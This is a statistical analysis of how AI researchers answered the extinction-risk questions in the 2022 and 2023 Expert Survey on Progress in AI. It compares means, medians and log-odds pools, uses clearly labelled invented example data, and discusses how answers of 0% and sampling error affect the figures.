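# Mean, median and log-odds pools of the extinction answers in the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers

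## The surveys, the questions and three ways to summarise the answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires about the future of artificial intelligence for researchers who have recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it with collaborators at several institutions, including the universities of Oxford and Bonn. The first round was in 2016. In 2022 the team added direct questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and in October 2023 it asked a much larger group the same questions.

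Each respondent answered with a probability, and the summary figure depends a good deal on the method used to combine the answers. For the broadest of the 2023 questions, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Averaging on the log-odds scale, which some forecasters prefer for probabilities, gives a third figure.

### Who took part

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts started with researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Another team wanted to survey the same population, so the two projects split the researchers randomly in half. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports contacting about 4,271 researchers. Of these, 738 answered at least part of the questionnaire between 12 June and 3 August 2022.

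The 2023 round had no such split and covered six venues: the conferences NeurIPS and ICML again, plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published there in 2022, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% the year before.

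The 2023 survey added four venues, which could make the two years hard to compare. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of both rounds, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They looked separately at the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and found opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The added venues are therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the 2022 and 2023 figures.

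### What the respondents read

Two types of question mention extinction, and they differ in more than wording.

The five-outcome question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible overall effects on humanity in the long run. These were "extremely good" (with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example), mildly good, neutral, mildly bad and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This report uses the percentage that each respondent gave to the last category.

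The direct questions have no scale of outcomes and no assumption that HLMI arrives. A respondent typed in one probability for one event: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions, which differ in the cause or the deadline:

- In the general question, the cause is "future AI advances", and there is no time limit.
- In the loss-of-control question, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
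- The 100-year question is the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. It was new in 2023.

None of the three questions is about extinction alone. A respondent who expects humanity to survive under the permanent rule of machines could reasonably give a high answer to any of them. AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to cover scenarios that amount to the end of humanity even if some people remain alive. As a result, nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

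The first event is any catastrophe from AI advances. The second and third are special cases of it, one limited to catastrophes that follow from loss of control and the other to catastrophes that happen this century. A consistent person cannot give either of these a higher probability than the first. But different people answered each version, so the summaries of the three groups need not follow that order.

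When cleaning the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues dropped two answers to the direct questions because they were below 0 or above 100. They also removed percent signs and replaced phrases that had an obvious numerical reading with the number, so "<20" became 20. By the same rule, "<1%" would presumably have become 1%. That hardly affects a mean or a median, but it can affect a log-odds pool, in which the difference between 1% and 0.01% is large.

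### Why so few people answered each version

Of the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey, 149 answered the general direct question about extinction and 162 answered the direct question about loss of control. Most of those who didn't answer a question never saw it, so the low counts don't mean that four out of five researchers declined to answer.

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts showed most questions to only some participants, whom the survey software chose at random. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, that they gave more people the questions that seemed more important or would benefit more from a large sample. No respondent saw more than one of the direct questions. Over 90% of the people who saw a given question answered it.

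In the 2023 survey, 1,321 people answered the general question, 661 the loss-of-control question and 655 the 100-year question, close to a 2:1:1 split. Each person answered only one of the three, so together they cover 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents. The five-outcome question went to everybody, and 2,704 people, or 97%, answered it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology gives these two percentages in reply to the complaint that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions. It points out that a reader who sees only the 655 answers to the 100-year question may overlook the other three quarters of the respondents, nearly all of whom answered the general or the loss-of-control question.

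The reply only partly applies to 2022. AI Impacts put the direct questions to only a subset of participants that year, and the two versions together received 311 answers, or 42% of the 738 respondents. The five-outcome question received 559, or 76%. Most of those who didn't answer it had probably stopped early, since it came at the third of seven steps in the questionnaire and only 536 people finished. So practically everyone answered both types of question in 2023, but not in 2022. It is also false that the 2022 respondents avoided the subject.

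A small random sample gives a less precise estimate. Precision is usually measured by the standard error of the mean, which is roughly how far the mean of a random sample tends to fall, by chance alone, from the mean of the whole group. For the general question, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points with the 149 answers of 2022 and about 0.6 points with the 1,321 answers of 2023. The two means were half a point apart. The standard error covers only chance variation in sampling, not any difference between people who took the survey and people who ignored the invitation.

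### The published results

The published figures include two measures of spread alongside the averages. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far the answers typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the first and third quartiles. When the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, a quarter of them lie at or below the first quartile and a quarter lie at or above the third, so the IQR is the width of the middle half.

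The figures below for the direct questions come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. The dashes are there because the preprint's table does not cover the five-outcome question. SD and IQR are in percentage points.

| Question | Year | Answers (n) | Mean | SD | Median | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 19 |
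| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 |
| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 29 |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 |
| Five-outcome, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 14% | – | 5% | – |
| Five-outcome, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | – | 5% | – |

Answers to the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years barely changed, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and the 2023 sample was several times larger. The medians and interquartile ranges were identical, and the means shifted by about a percentage point or less. The mean answer to the five-outcome question fell more, from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

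The IQR column gives only the distance between the quartiles, but we can guess the quartiles themselves because people tend to answer in round numbers. A width of 19 around a median of 5% fits quartiles of 1% and 20%. A width of 29 fits 1% and 30%, and 19.9 fits 0.1% and 20%. If these guesses are right, about a quarter of respondents to the general question gave 1% or less and about a quarter gave 20% or more.

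AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026, so the table stops at 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in July 2025 that they should be out soon. She was replying to a forum post asking for newer surveys, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The FAQ, which dates from after the journal paper's publication, still lists the results as coming soon. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, still used the 2023 general question for comparison.

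### Mean, median and log-odds pool

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. It is also called the linear pool in the literature on combining forecasts. Grace and colleagues used the mean for their best-known result, the forecast that HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. They fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, showing how the probability of HLMI rises over the years, and took the mean of the curves.

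The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents put the probability of extinction at 5% or more, and at least half put it at 5% or less. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

The log-odds pool is the mean of the answers' log-odds, converted back to a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no lower or upper limit. If L is the ordinary mean of the answers' log-odds, the pooled probability is p = e^L/(1+e^L).

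Suppose that three people give 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 61/3, or 20.3%. The median is 10%. For the log-odds pool the conversions are:

| Answer | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The three log-odds add up to −6.79, so their mean is −2.26. Since e^(−2.26) is about 0.104, the pooled odds are 0.104 to 1, and the pooled probability is 0.104/1.104, or 9.4%. Multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root gives the same pooled odds, so some writers call this method the geometric mean of odds.

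So the three answers have a mean of 20.3%, a median of 10% and a log-odds pool of 9.4%. In percentage points, 50% is 40 points above 10%, while 1% is only 9 points below it, so the high answer pulls the mean up. In log-odds the two gaps are almost equal, 2.20 above and 2.40 below, so the high and low answers nearly offset each other and the pool is close to the middle answer.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, rather than of the odds, gives inconsistent results for an event and its opposite. If three people put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%, the geometric mean is 7.9%. Their probabilities of no catastrophe are 99%, 90% and 50%, and the geometric mean of those is 76.4%. The two pooled figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to about 84%. Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem, because switching to the opposite event only changes the sign of each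 log-odds. It gives 9.4% for catastrophe and 90.6% for no catastrophe. The ordinary mean also gives two figures that add up to 100%.

If the most sceptical of the three says 0.1% instead of 1%, the median stays at 10% and the mean falls only from 20.3% to 20.0%, but the log-odds pool falls by about half, from 9.4% to 4.6%. If the most sceptical answer stays at 1% and the most worried person says 90% instead of 50%, the mean rises to 33.7% and the log-odds pool to 17.8%, while the median is still 10%.

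The means, medians and spreads in the table of results are not enough to calculate the survey's log-odds pool exactly. That requires the individual answers, which AI Impacts has released in anonymised form. Some of those answers are 0%, which has no finite log-odds, so anyone calculating the pool must first choose a value to replace them.

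## Why the same answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%

The mean answer to the general extinction question in 2023 (16.2%) was more than three times the median (5%) because most respondents gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones. An answer of 80% raises the mean much more than an answer of 6% does, but the two have the same effect on the median because both are above it.

### The shape of the answers

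If the quartiles were about 1% and 20%, as the interquartile range of 19 points suggests, the first quartile was 4 points below the median and the third was 15 points above it. Such a distribution is skewed to the right, meaning that the answers bunch at the low end and thin out slowly towards the high end.

Grace and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 23 points, which is larger than the mean of 16.2% and shows that the answers are skewed. Nobody can answer less than 0%, so no answer is more than 16.2 points below the mean. The standard deviation can only be as large as 23 points if many answers are far above the mean.

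The published shares also imply that answers of 10% or more contributed at least 13.4 points of the 16.2% mean. About 47% of respondents gave such answers and at least half answered 5% or less, so at most 3% were in between. Even if everyone in the lower half had answered exactly 5%, and the people in between just under 10%, together they would have contributed only 2.8 points. The 47% must have contributed the rest, so their average answer was at least 28%.

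Questions unrelated to extinction can produce the same kind of gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers about when AI will reach various milestones. The probability that machines could do every human job within 50 years had a median of 10% and a mean of 24.7%. For HLMI within ten years, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. One would expect this gap whenever most people think an event is unlikely and some strongly disagree. The order reverses for dates so distant that most respondents consider full automation nearly certain, because a minority of low answers then pulls the mean below the median.

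### Twenty invented answers

A small set of numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The illustrative sample below is invented, and none of it comes from the survey's data. In percent, the twenty answers are:

0, 0, 0.1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80

They add up to 323.1, so the mean is 323.1/20, or 16.2%. The tenth and eleventh answers are both 5%, which makes the median 5%. The middle of the lower ten is 1% and the middle of the upper ten is 20%, so the interquartile range is 19 points. The match with the published statistics of the 2023 general question is close:

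| Statistic | Survey | Illustrative sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Interquartile range | 19 points | 19 points |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 23.1 points |
| Share answering 10% or more | 47% | 45% |

Many other lists would fit about as well. Each invented answer stands for about 66 real respondents, so the list can't show how many people gave any particular number. The two answers of 0% are especially uncertain. Changing both to 0.01% would leave every figure in the table the same, but it would change a log-odds pool.

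### What makes up the mean

The three highest answers in the sample, 50%, 70% and 80%, add up to 200, which is 62% of the total of 323.1. The eleven people who answered 5% or less are a majority of the sample, but their answers make up only 7% of the total.

In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Katja Grace (2023) drew each respondent's answer to the 2022 five-outcome question as a column and ordered the columns by the probability of the worst outcome. The mean is the share of the chart's area that the worst outcome covers, and the median is its height halfway along the chart. If the twenty invented answers were drawn this way, most of the worst outcome's area would be in the last three columns, far from the middle of the chart, where the median is.

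As in the earlier example with three people, differences among low answers hardly change the mean. In the illustrative sample, changing all eight answers below 5% to 0% would lower the mean only from 16.2% to 15.8%. Raising the single answer of 50% to 80% would add 1.5 points, a change more than three times as large.

In its FAQ on the survey, AI Impacts accepts that many respondents who answered 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. It adds that this difference doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean, and the arithmetic supports this. The mean depends far more on whether the answers of 50% and above are accurate.

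One way to reduce that sensitivity is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the same number of answers at each end and averages the rest. The results for the illustrative sample are:

| Answers dropped at each end | Answers left | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16.2% |
| 1 | 18 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 14 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 7.1% |
| 9 | 2 | 5% |

Dropping the two highest and two lowest answers lowers the mean by a third, to 10.8%. The two highest are 70% and 80% and the two lowest are both 0%, so removing the zeros raises the mean by less than removing the high answers lowers it. The last row keeps only the middle two answers, and their mean is the median. Different amounts of trimming therefore give different figures between 5% and 16%.

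Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means when they tested whether timeline forecasts had changed between 2022 and 2023, but they reported ordinary means for the extinction questions. Trimming makes most sense if the highest and lowest answers are likely to be mistakes. If the people who answered 70% and 80% meant it, a trimmed mean leaves out the opinions of the most worried researchers.

### Are the high answers mistakes?

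The survey's data cleaning removed two answers because they were outside the range from 0 to 100. This rule cannot detect mistakes within that range, such as typing 80 instead of 8, or typing 0.1 to mean a probability of one in ten, which would be recorded as 0.1%.

The timeline answers were easier to check because each respondent gave probabilities for three dates. The probability that a milestone has been reached cannot fall as time passes, and Grace and colleagues threw out the 555 sets of answers in which it did, about 3% of the 17,793 they examined. The extinction question is much simpler and requires only one number, so its error rate is probably lower.

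Mistaken answers could explain a small part of the gap between the mean and the median, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it. If 3% of the answers were random numbers between 0 and 100, with an average of 50%, the mean without them would be about 15.2% instead of 16.2%. Isolated typing errors would matter even less. About 18 people would have to type 80 instead of 8 to raise the mean of the 1,321 answers by one percentage point.

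Another question in the survey asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much funding, computing or other inputs. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. They don't say this about the extinction answers, and the question about inputs is much harder to understand.

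Respondents also gave high answers to a question that partly guards against mistakes. The five-outcome question had them divide 100% among the outcomes, so anyone who put 50% on the worst had only 50% left for the other four. According to Grace's 2023 post, 9% of respondents put at least 50% on the worst outcome in 2022, up from 3% in 2016. It seems unlikely that so many did so by accident.

The higher answers also don't seem to come mainly from people who had never considered the subject. The median for extinction was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because worry may lead people to think about the topic more, and a median is a poor guide to who gave the answers of 50% and above.

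More generally, people may not mean the numbers they give. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated extinction risks. One group first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who saw the ordinary question.

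AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%, let alone 50%. That seems right, but the experiment may also mean that many people have no settled probability in mind until they see a scale in the question, which the rounding argument doesn't address. If AI researchers are similar, different wording could lower both the mean and the median, so this doubt is no reason to prefer one over the other.

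Most of the high answers are probably sincere, though a few are probably slips. A researcher can sincerely answer 80%, or 0%, and still be badly wrong.

### Why the median jumps

Unlike the mean, the median doesn't depend on how far the other answers lie from the middle, so a few large answers have little effect on it. Nine people in the illustrative sample answered 10% or more. If all nine had said exactly 10%, the mean would be 5.7%, and if all nine had said 100%, it would be 46.2%. The median would be 5% in both cases. A reader who knows only the median can't tell a group with mild concerns from one in which nearly half the members expect disaster.

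The median also moves in jumps, because people like round numbers. Many respondents answer 5% or 10%, and few answer 6% or 8%. As opinion shifts, the median can stay at 5% for a long time and then jump to 10%. In the illustrative sample, changing two of the three 5% answers to 10% raises the median from 5% to 10%, but raises the mean by only half a point, to 16.7%.

The real results in 2023 were close to such a jump. On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, that share was four percentage points higher, at 51%, and the median was twice as high, at 10%.

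A small share of respondents could have changed the median a lot. About 620 of the 1,321 respondents to the general question answered 10% or more, and 661 would have been enough for a median of 10%. So if about 40 more people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. The loss-of-control question was even closer. There, 340 of 661 respondents (51.4%) answered 10% or more, and if ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

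In 2022, too, the median was 5% for the question about catastrophe from AI and 10% for the question about loss of control, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Katja Grace noticed this when the first results came in. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (4 August 2022), she suggested that it might just be because different people saw each question and "the median is quite near the divide between 5% and 10%". AI Impacts also listed chance differences between the groups as a possible explanation on its survey page.

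The 2022 groups were small enough that chance could plausibly explain the gap between their medians. In a group of about 150 people, the share answering 10% or more would typically be off by about 4 percentage points because of random sampling, which is as large as the difference between the two shares in 2023. But the same pair of medians appeared again in the larger 2023 groups, so chance may not fully explain the gap.

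Round numbers can also keep the median the same when some answers change, because many people give the same number. AI Impacts considers a worst case for the 2023 survey, in which the least worried 5% of people dropped out before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be roughly the current 45th percentile, which is still 5% for the three direct questions combined. AI Impacts offers this as a sign that dropouts did not create the 5% result, and the argument is good. It also means that opinion could have shifted somewhat without changing the median. The unchanged 5% in 2022 and 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of stable views on its own, but the means were also similar, at 15.7% and 16.2%.

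### "Greater than 10%" or "10% or higher"

In the text of the published paper, Grace and colleagues write that 47%, 51% and 41% of respondents to the three direct questions gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The figure showing these shares is labelled "10% or higher", which would also include answers of exactly 10%. This small inconsistency matters because answers bunch at round numbers, so a large group probably answered exactly 10%.

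The 51% reported for the loss-of-control question must include people who answered exactly 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would also have been above 10%, but the published median is exactly 10%. The wording in the paper's abstract, "at least a 10% chance", agrees with the figure, as does "10% or more" in the summary that AI Impacts published in January 2024.

In the illustrative sample, 45% of the answers are 10% or higher, but only 30% are greater than 10%. The sample is invented, so we can't use it to estimate the size of this difference in the survey. But anyone who repeats the wording in the text could be overstating the number of very worried researchers by a wide margin.

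### Why sampling error does not explain the gap

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, SD/√n. For the general question in 2023 this is 23/√1,321, or 23/36.3, which is about 0.6 percentage points. The results for all five groups are:

| Question | Year | SD | Answers (n) | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 22.1 | 149 | 1.8 |
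| General | 2023 | 23 | 1,321 | 0.6 |
| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 26.2 | 162 | 2.1 |
| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 26 | 661 | 1.0 |
| 100-year | 2023 | 22.2 | 655 | 0.9 |

If the respondents were a random sample, their mean would fall within two standard errors of the whole group's mean about 95% of the time. For the general question in 2023, that gives a range of roughly 15% to 17.5%. The median of 5% is almost 18 standard errors below the mean.

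The mean and the median are different calculations on the same answers, and in a skewed group they differ even when everybody responds. Sampling error is the difference between a calculation's result for a sample and its result for the whole group, so those 18 standard errors are not a sign that either figure is wrong. The 2023 survey had nearly nine times as many answers to the general question as the 2022 survey, which cut the standard error to about a third, but the gap between mean and median stayed about the same, at 10.7 points in 2022 and 11.2 points in 2023.

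Sampling error can affect the median by changing the share of people on each side of the jump. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered the general question with 10% or more. That share has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so it was a little over two standard errors short of the half needed for a median of 10%, and a repeat with a different random sample would usually give 5% again. On the loss-of-control question, the share answering 10% or more was 51.4%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, which put it less than one standard error above half. Even if 51.4% is exactly right for the whole group, about one sample in four of that size would have a median below 10%.

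## The log-odds pool and the problem of answers of 0% and 100%

The exact values of the lowest answers barely affect the mean or the median, but they strongly affect a log-odds pool. A single answer of 0% is enough to make the pool 0%.

This problem affects the ESPAI results because, according to AI Impacts, a quarter of the people who answered the five-outcome question in 2022 put 0% on "extremely bad". Anyone calculating a log-odds pool has to decide what those people meant, and that choice can easily halve the result.

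### The calculation

To get the pool, we convert each answer to log-odds, average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability, as in the earlier example with three people.

The illustrative sample of twenty invented answers contains two answers of 0%. Leaving those out for the moment, the other eighteen have these log-odds:

| Answer | Number of people | Log-odds of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
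| 0.1% | 1 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 3 | −4.60 | −13.79 |
| 2% | 1 | −3.89 | −3.89 |
| 3% | 1 | −3.48 | −3.48 |
| 5% | 3 | −2.94 | −8.83 |
| 10% | 3 | −2.20 | −6.59 |
| 20% | 2 | −1.39 | −2.77 |
| 30% | 1 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The totals add up to −44.87, and dividing by 18 gives −2.493. Since e^(−2.493) is about 0.0827, the pooled probability is 0.0827/1.0827, or 7.6%.

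Going from 10% to 1% lowers the log-odds by 2.40, and going from 1% to 0.1% lowers them by another 2.31. The two steps are nearly equal because each divides the odds by about ten, from 1:9 to 1:99 and then to 1:999. In percentage points, the first step is ten times as large as the second.

There is a good argument for counting the difference between 1% and 0.1% so heavily. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on the strength of the evidence. Evidence that moves someone from 1% to 10% multiplies their odds by 11, and it would move someone at 0.1% only to about 1.1%. So moving from 0.1% to 1% takes about as much evidence as moving from 1% to 10%.

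The argument assumes that the person who answered 0.1% chose the number with some care. Adamczewski shares this reservation. He finds the method appealing in theory but recommends it only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value, and he worries that they may be overconfident.

Because the log-odds scale treats an event and its opposite alike, answers of 100% cause the same trouble as answers of 0%.

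### Why a single 0% is enough

As a probability approaches zero, its log-odds fall without limit, and at exactly 0% they are minus infinity. The average of minus infinity and any number of finite values is still minus infinity, which converts back to 0%. Multiplying the odds together gives the same result, since one factor of zero makes the product zero.

Suppose that 1,320 researchers answered 50% and one answered 0%. The mean would be 49.96% and the median 50%, but the log-odds pool would be 0%. If that one researcher had answered 100% instead, the pool would be 100%. If one researcher answered 0% and another answered 100%, the pool would be undefined, because the sum of the log-odds would include both minus infinity and plus infinity.

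Adamczewski ran into this problem with the survey's timing questions. He had fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, and for nearly every year many of the curves were so close to 0 or 1 that the pool became 0 or 1 too. This happened partly because computers can store a probability of 10^(−18) but round 1 − 10^(−18) to exactly 1, so a curve near 1 reaches certainty sooner than an equally extreme curve near 0. Storing the numbers differently could fix the rounding, but it wouldn't help with the many respondents who had typed 0% or 100%.

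A pooled figure of 0% would make some sense if everyone who answered 0% meant it literally, but few people can mean that their probability is exactly zero. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so no evidence, however strong, could ever change their mind. The introduction to the 2022 questionnaire by AI Impacts mentioned "substantial uncertainties" and asked only for "current best guesses".

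The timing questions also suggest that respondents used 0% quite freely. In Adamczewski's table of the 2023 answers, the median probability that machines could do every human job within ten years is 0%, so at least half of the people asked answered 0%. At least 15% answered 0% even for 50 years. Some of them may have been very confident, but it seems more likely that they meant "too unlikely to bother with" than "impossible".

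### Ways to handle the zeros

Each way of avoiding a pool of 0% involves an assumption about the people who answered 0%. The figures in the last column are for the illustrative sample.

| Treatment | Assumption about someone who typed 0 | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer out | It contains no information | 7.6% |
| Raise everything below 1% to 1% | Differences below 1% mean little | 7.0% |
| Replace only 0%, with 1% | The person meant "just under 1%" | 6.3% |
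| Replace only 0%, with 0.5% | The person rounded down from just under 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Drop the two highest and two lowest answers | Extreme answers at both ends are unreliable | 5.0% |
| Take the median of the log-odds | The person's probability is below the middle answer | 5% |
| Change nothing | The person considers the event impossible | 0% |

Leaving out the answers of 0% is the simplest way to handle them and probably the worst. Removing an answer from an average has the same effect as replacing it with the average of the rest, so this method counts the two most sceptical people in the sample as if they had answered 7.6%. The person who answered 0.1% was less sceptical than they were, but that answer stays in and pulls the pool down.

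Leaving out the zeros can even move the pool in the wrong direction. If two more people in the sample, who had answered 0.1% and 1%, switched to 0%, the group would be more sceptical, but the pool without zeros would rise from 7.6% to 11.1%.

Dropping the extinction answers of 0% would be reasonable if most of them were mistakes, but Grace and colleagues raised that suspicion about a different question.

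Winsorizing keeps answers of 0% and 100% in the calculation by raising every answer below some minimum to that minimum and lowering every answer above a matching maximum to that maximum. A minimum of 1% needs a maximum of 99%, or the pool would no longer treat an event and its opposite alike. Winsorizing also changes answers that caused no problem. In the sample, a 1% minimum raises the 0.1% answer to 1% along with the two zeros, which makes sense only if one doubts that people can tell such small probabilities apart.

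Someone who believes the zeros are rounded numbers can replace them and leave the other answers unchanged. A respondent who rounds to the nearest whole percent would type 0 for anything below 0.5%. One who thinks in steps such as 1%, 5% and 10% might type 0 for anything below 1%. Replacing 0% with 0.5% or 1% gives the highest pool consistent with that rounding, because each value is the top of its range.

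The pool also depends on how the true probabilities behind the 0% answers are spread. If they lay evenly between 0% and 0.5%, their ordinary average would be 0.25%, but their average on the log-odds scale would be about 0.18%, because the lowest values count for more. The sample's pool would then be 5.3%. If these respondents meant a tiny fraction of a percent, as AI Impacts considers possible, even 0.18% is far too high.

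Trimming before averaging the log-odds works well on the illustrative sample. Dropping two answers at each end removes both zeros, the 70% and the 80%, and gives 5.0%. Dropping three at each end gives 5.4%, and dropping five gives 5.3%. The trimmed mean varied much more, falling from 10.8% with two answers dropped at each end to 7.1% with five. But trimming has to remove every zero, or the pool is still 0%. For the 2022 five-outcome question, that would mean dropping the lowest quarter of the answers and, for balance, the highest quarter.

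The median of the log-odds requires the weakest assumption, but it adds nothing to the ordinary median. Converting the answers to log-odds does not change their order, so the same answer stays in the middle. The two medians can differ only when the number of answers is even and the middle two are unequal. If those two were 5% and 10%, the ordinary median would be 7.5%, and the median of the log-odds, converted back to a percentage, would be 7.1%.

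The survey team faced a similar problem with questions about how many years a milestone would take, because some respondents wrote "never". For the 2022 data, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the largest number of years anyone else had given, and for the 2023 data with 100 million years. They found that the choice of limit did not affect their analysis.

On another question, three people answered that their field had made 0% of the progress needed to reach human-level ability. The team had to divide by these answers to calculate forecasts, so it changed each 0 to 0.00000000098989. This did little harm because the team reported the median of the forecasts. The same replacement would badly distort a log-odds pool. Changing the two zeros in the illustrative sample to 0.00000000098989% would reduce the pool to 0.8%.

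### How much the floor changes the result

With a floor, the calculation always produces a number, but the number depends heavily on where the floor is. For the illustrative sample:

| Floor | Answers raised to the floor | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 16.7% |
| 1% | 3 | 7.0% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 4.1% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 3.2% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2 | 2.6% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

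A floor of 10% gives almost the same figure as the ordinary mean of 16.2%. Adamczewski found that the mean of the real timing answers was also roughly equal to a log-odds pool that treated answers below 10% as 10% and answers above 90% as 90%. He considers this adjustment extreme, partly because half of the respondents had to name the years in which a milestone would be 10% and 90% likely. It would be even stranger for the general extinction question, since more than half of the answers were below 10%.

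He also tried floors of 1% and 0.1% on the timing answers. He calls the choice of floor "highly subjective" and concludes that this kind of pool is not suitable as a headline result.

Making the floor ten times lower divides the odds of each answer at the floor by about ten, because odds are almost equal to probabilities when the probabilities are small. This lowers the log-odds of each of those answers by about ln 10, or 2.30. If a share f of all answers lie at the floor and the rest stay the same, the mean log-odds fall by about f × ln 10. The pooled odds are e raised to the mean log-odds, so they are multiplied by about e^(−f × ln 10), which equals 10^(−f).

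In the illustrative sample, two of the twenty answers are 0%, so f is 0.1 and each tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−0.1), or 0.794. Lowering the floor from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the pooled odds from 0.05317 to 0.04223, and the pool from 5.0% to 4.1%. Two more tenfold cuts, to a floor of 0.0001%, reduce the pool to 2.6%.

Only answers at or below the new floor count towards f. When the floor is lowered from 1% to 0.1%, these are the two answers of 0% and the one of 0.1%, so f is 0.15. The three actual answers of 1% don't change.

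However small the share f of 0% answers is, each tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−f), so the pool keeps falling towards zero. Answers of 100% have the opposite effect. If a share g of answers lie at a matching ceiling, the factor becomes 10^(g−f). When equally many people answer 0% and 100%, their log-odds cancel out, as if they had all answered 50%.

The floor matters far more when many answers are zero. If f is 0.25, each tenfold reduction in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by 0.56. For the 2022 five-outcome question, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.01% would therefore cut the pooled odds by at least two-thirds.

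### How many people answered 0% or 100%

The 25% from the 2022 five-outcome question is the only exact share of zeros among the published extinction results. For the 2023 version, Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% gave 0% to the bad one. Some of that 36% probably gave 0% only to the good outcome, which would make the true share lower.

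The shares of respondents who answered 0% or 100% to the direct questions are unpublished, but the summary statistics limit how large they can be. If the first quartile of the 2023 general question is 1%, no more than about a quarter of respondents answered 0%. The standard deviation of 23 points limits the share who answered 100%. Each such answer is 83.8 points above the mean of 16.2%, so its squared distance from the mean is about 7,022. The average squared distance for all respondents is 23², or 529, so at most 529/7,022 of them, about 7.5%, can have answered 100%.

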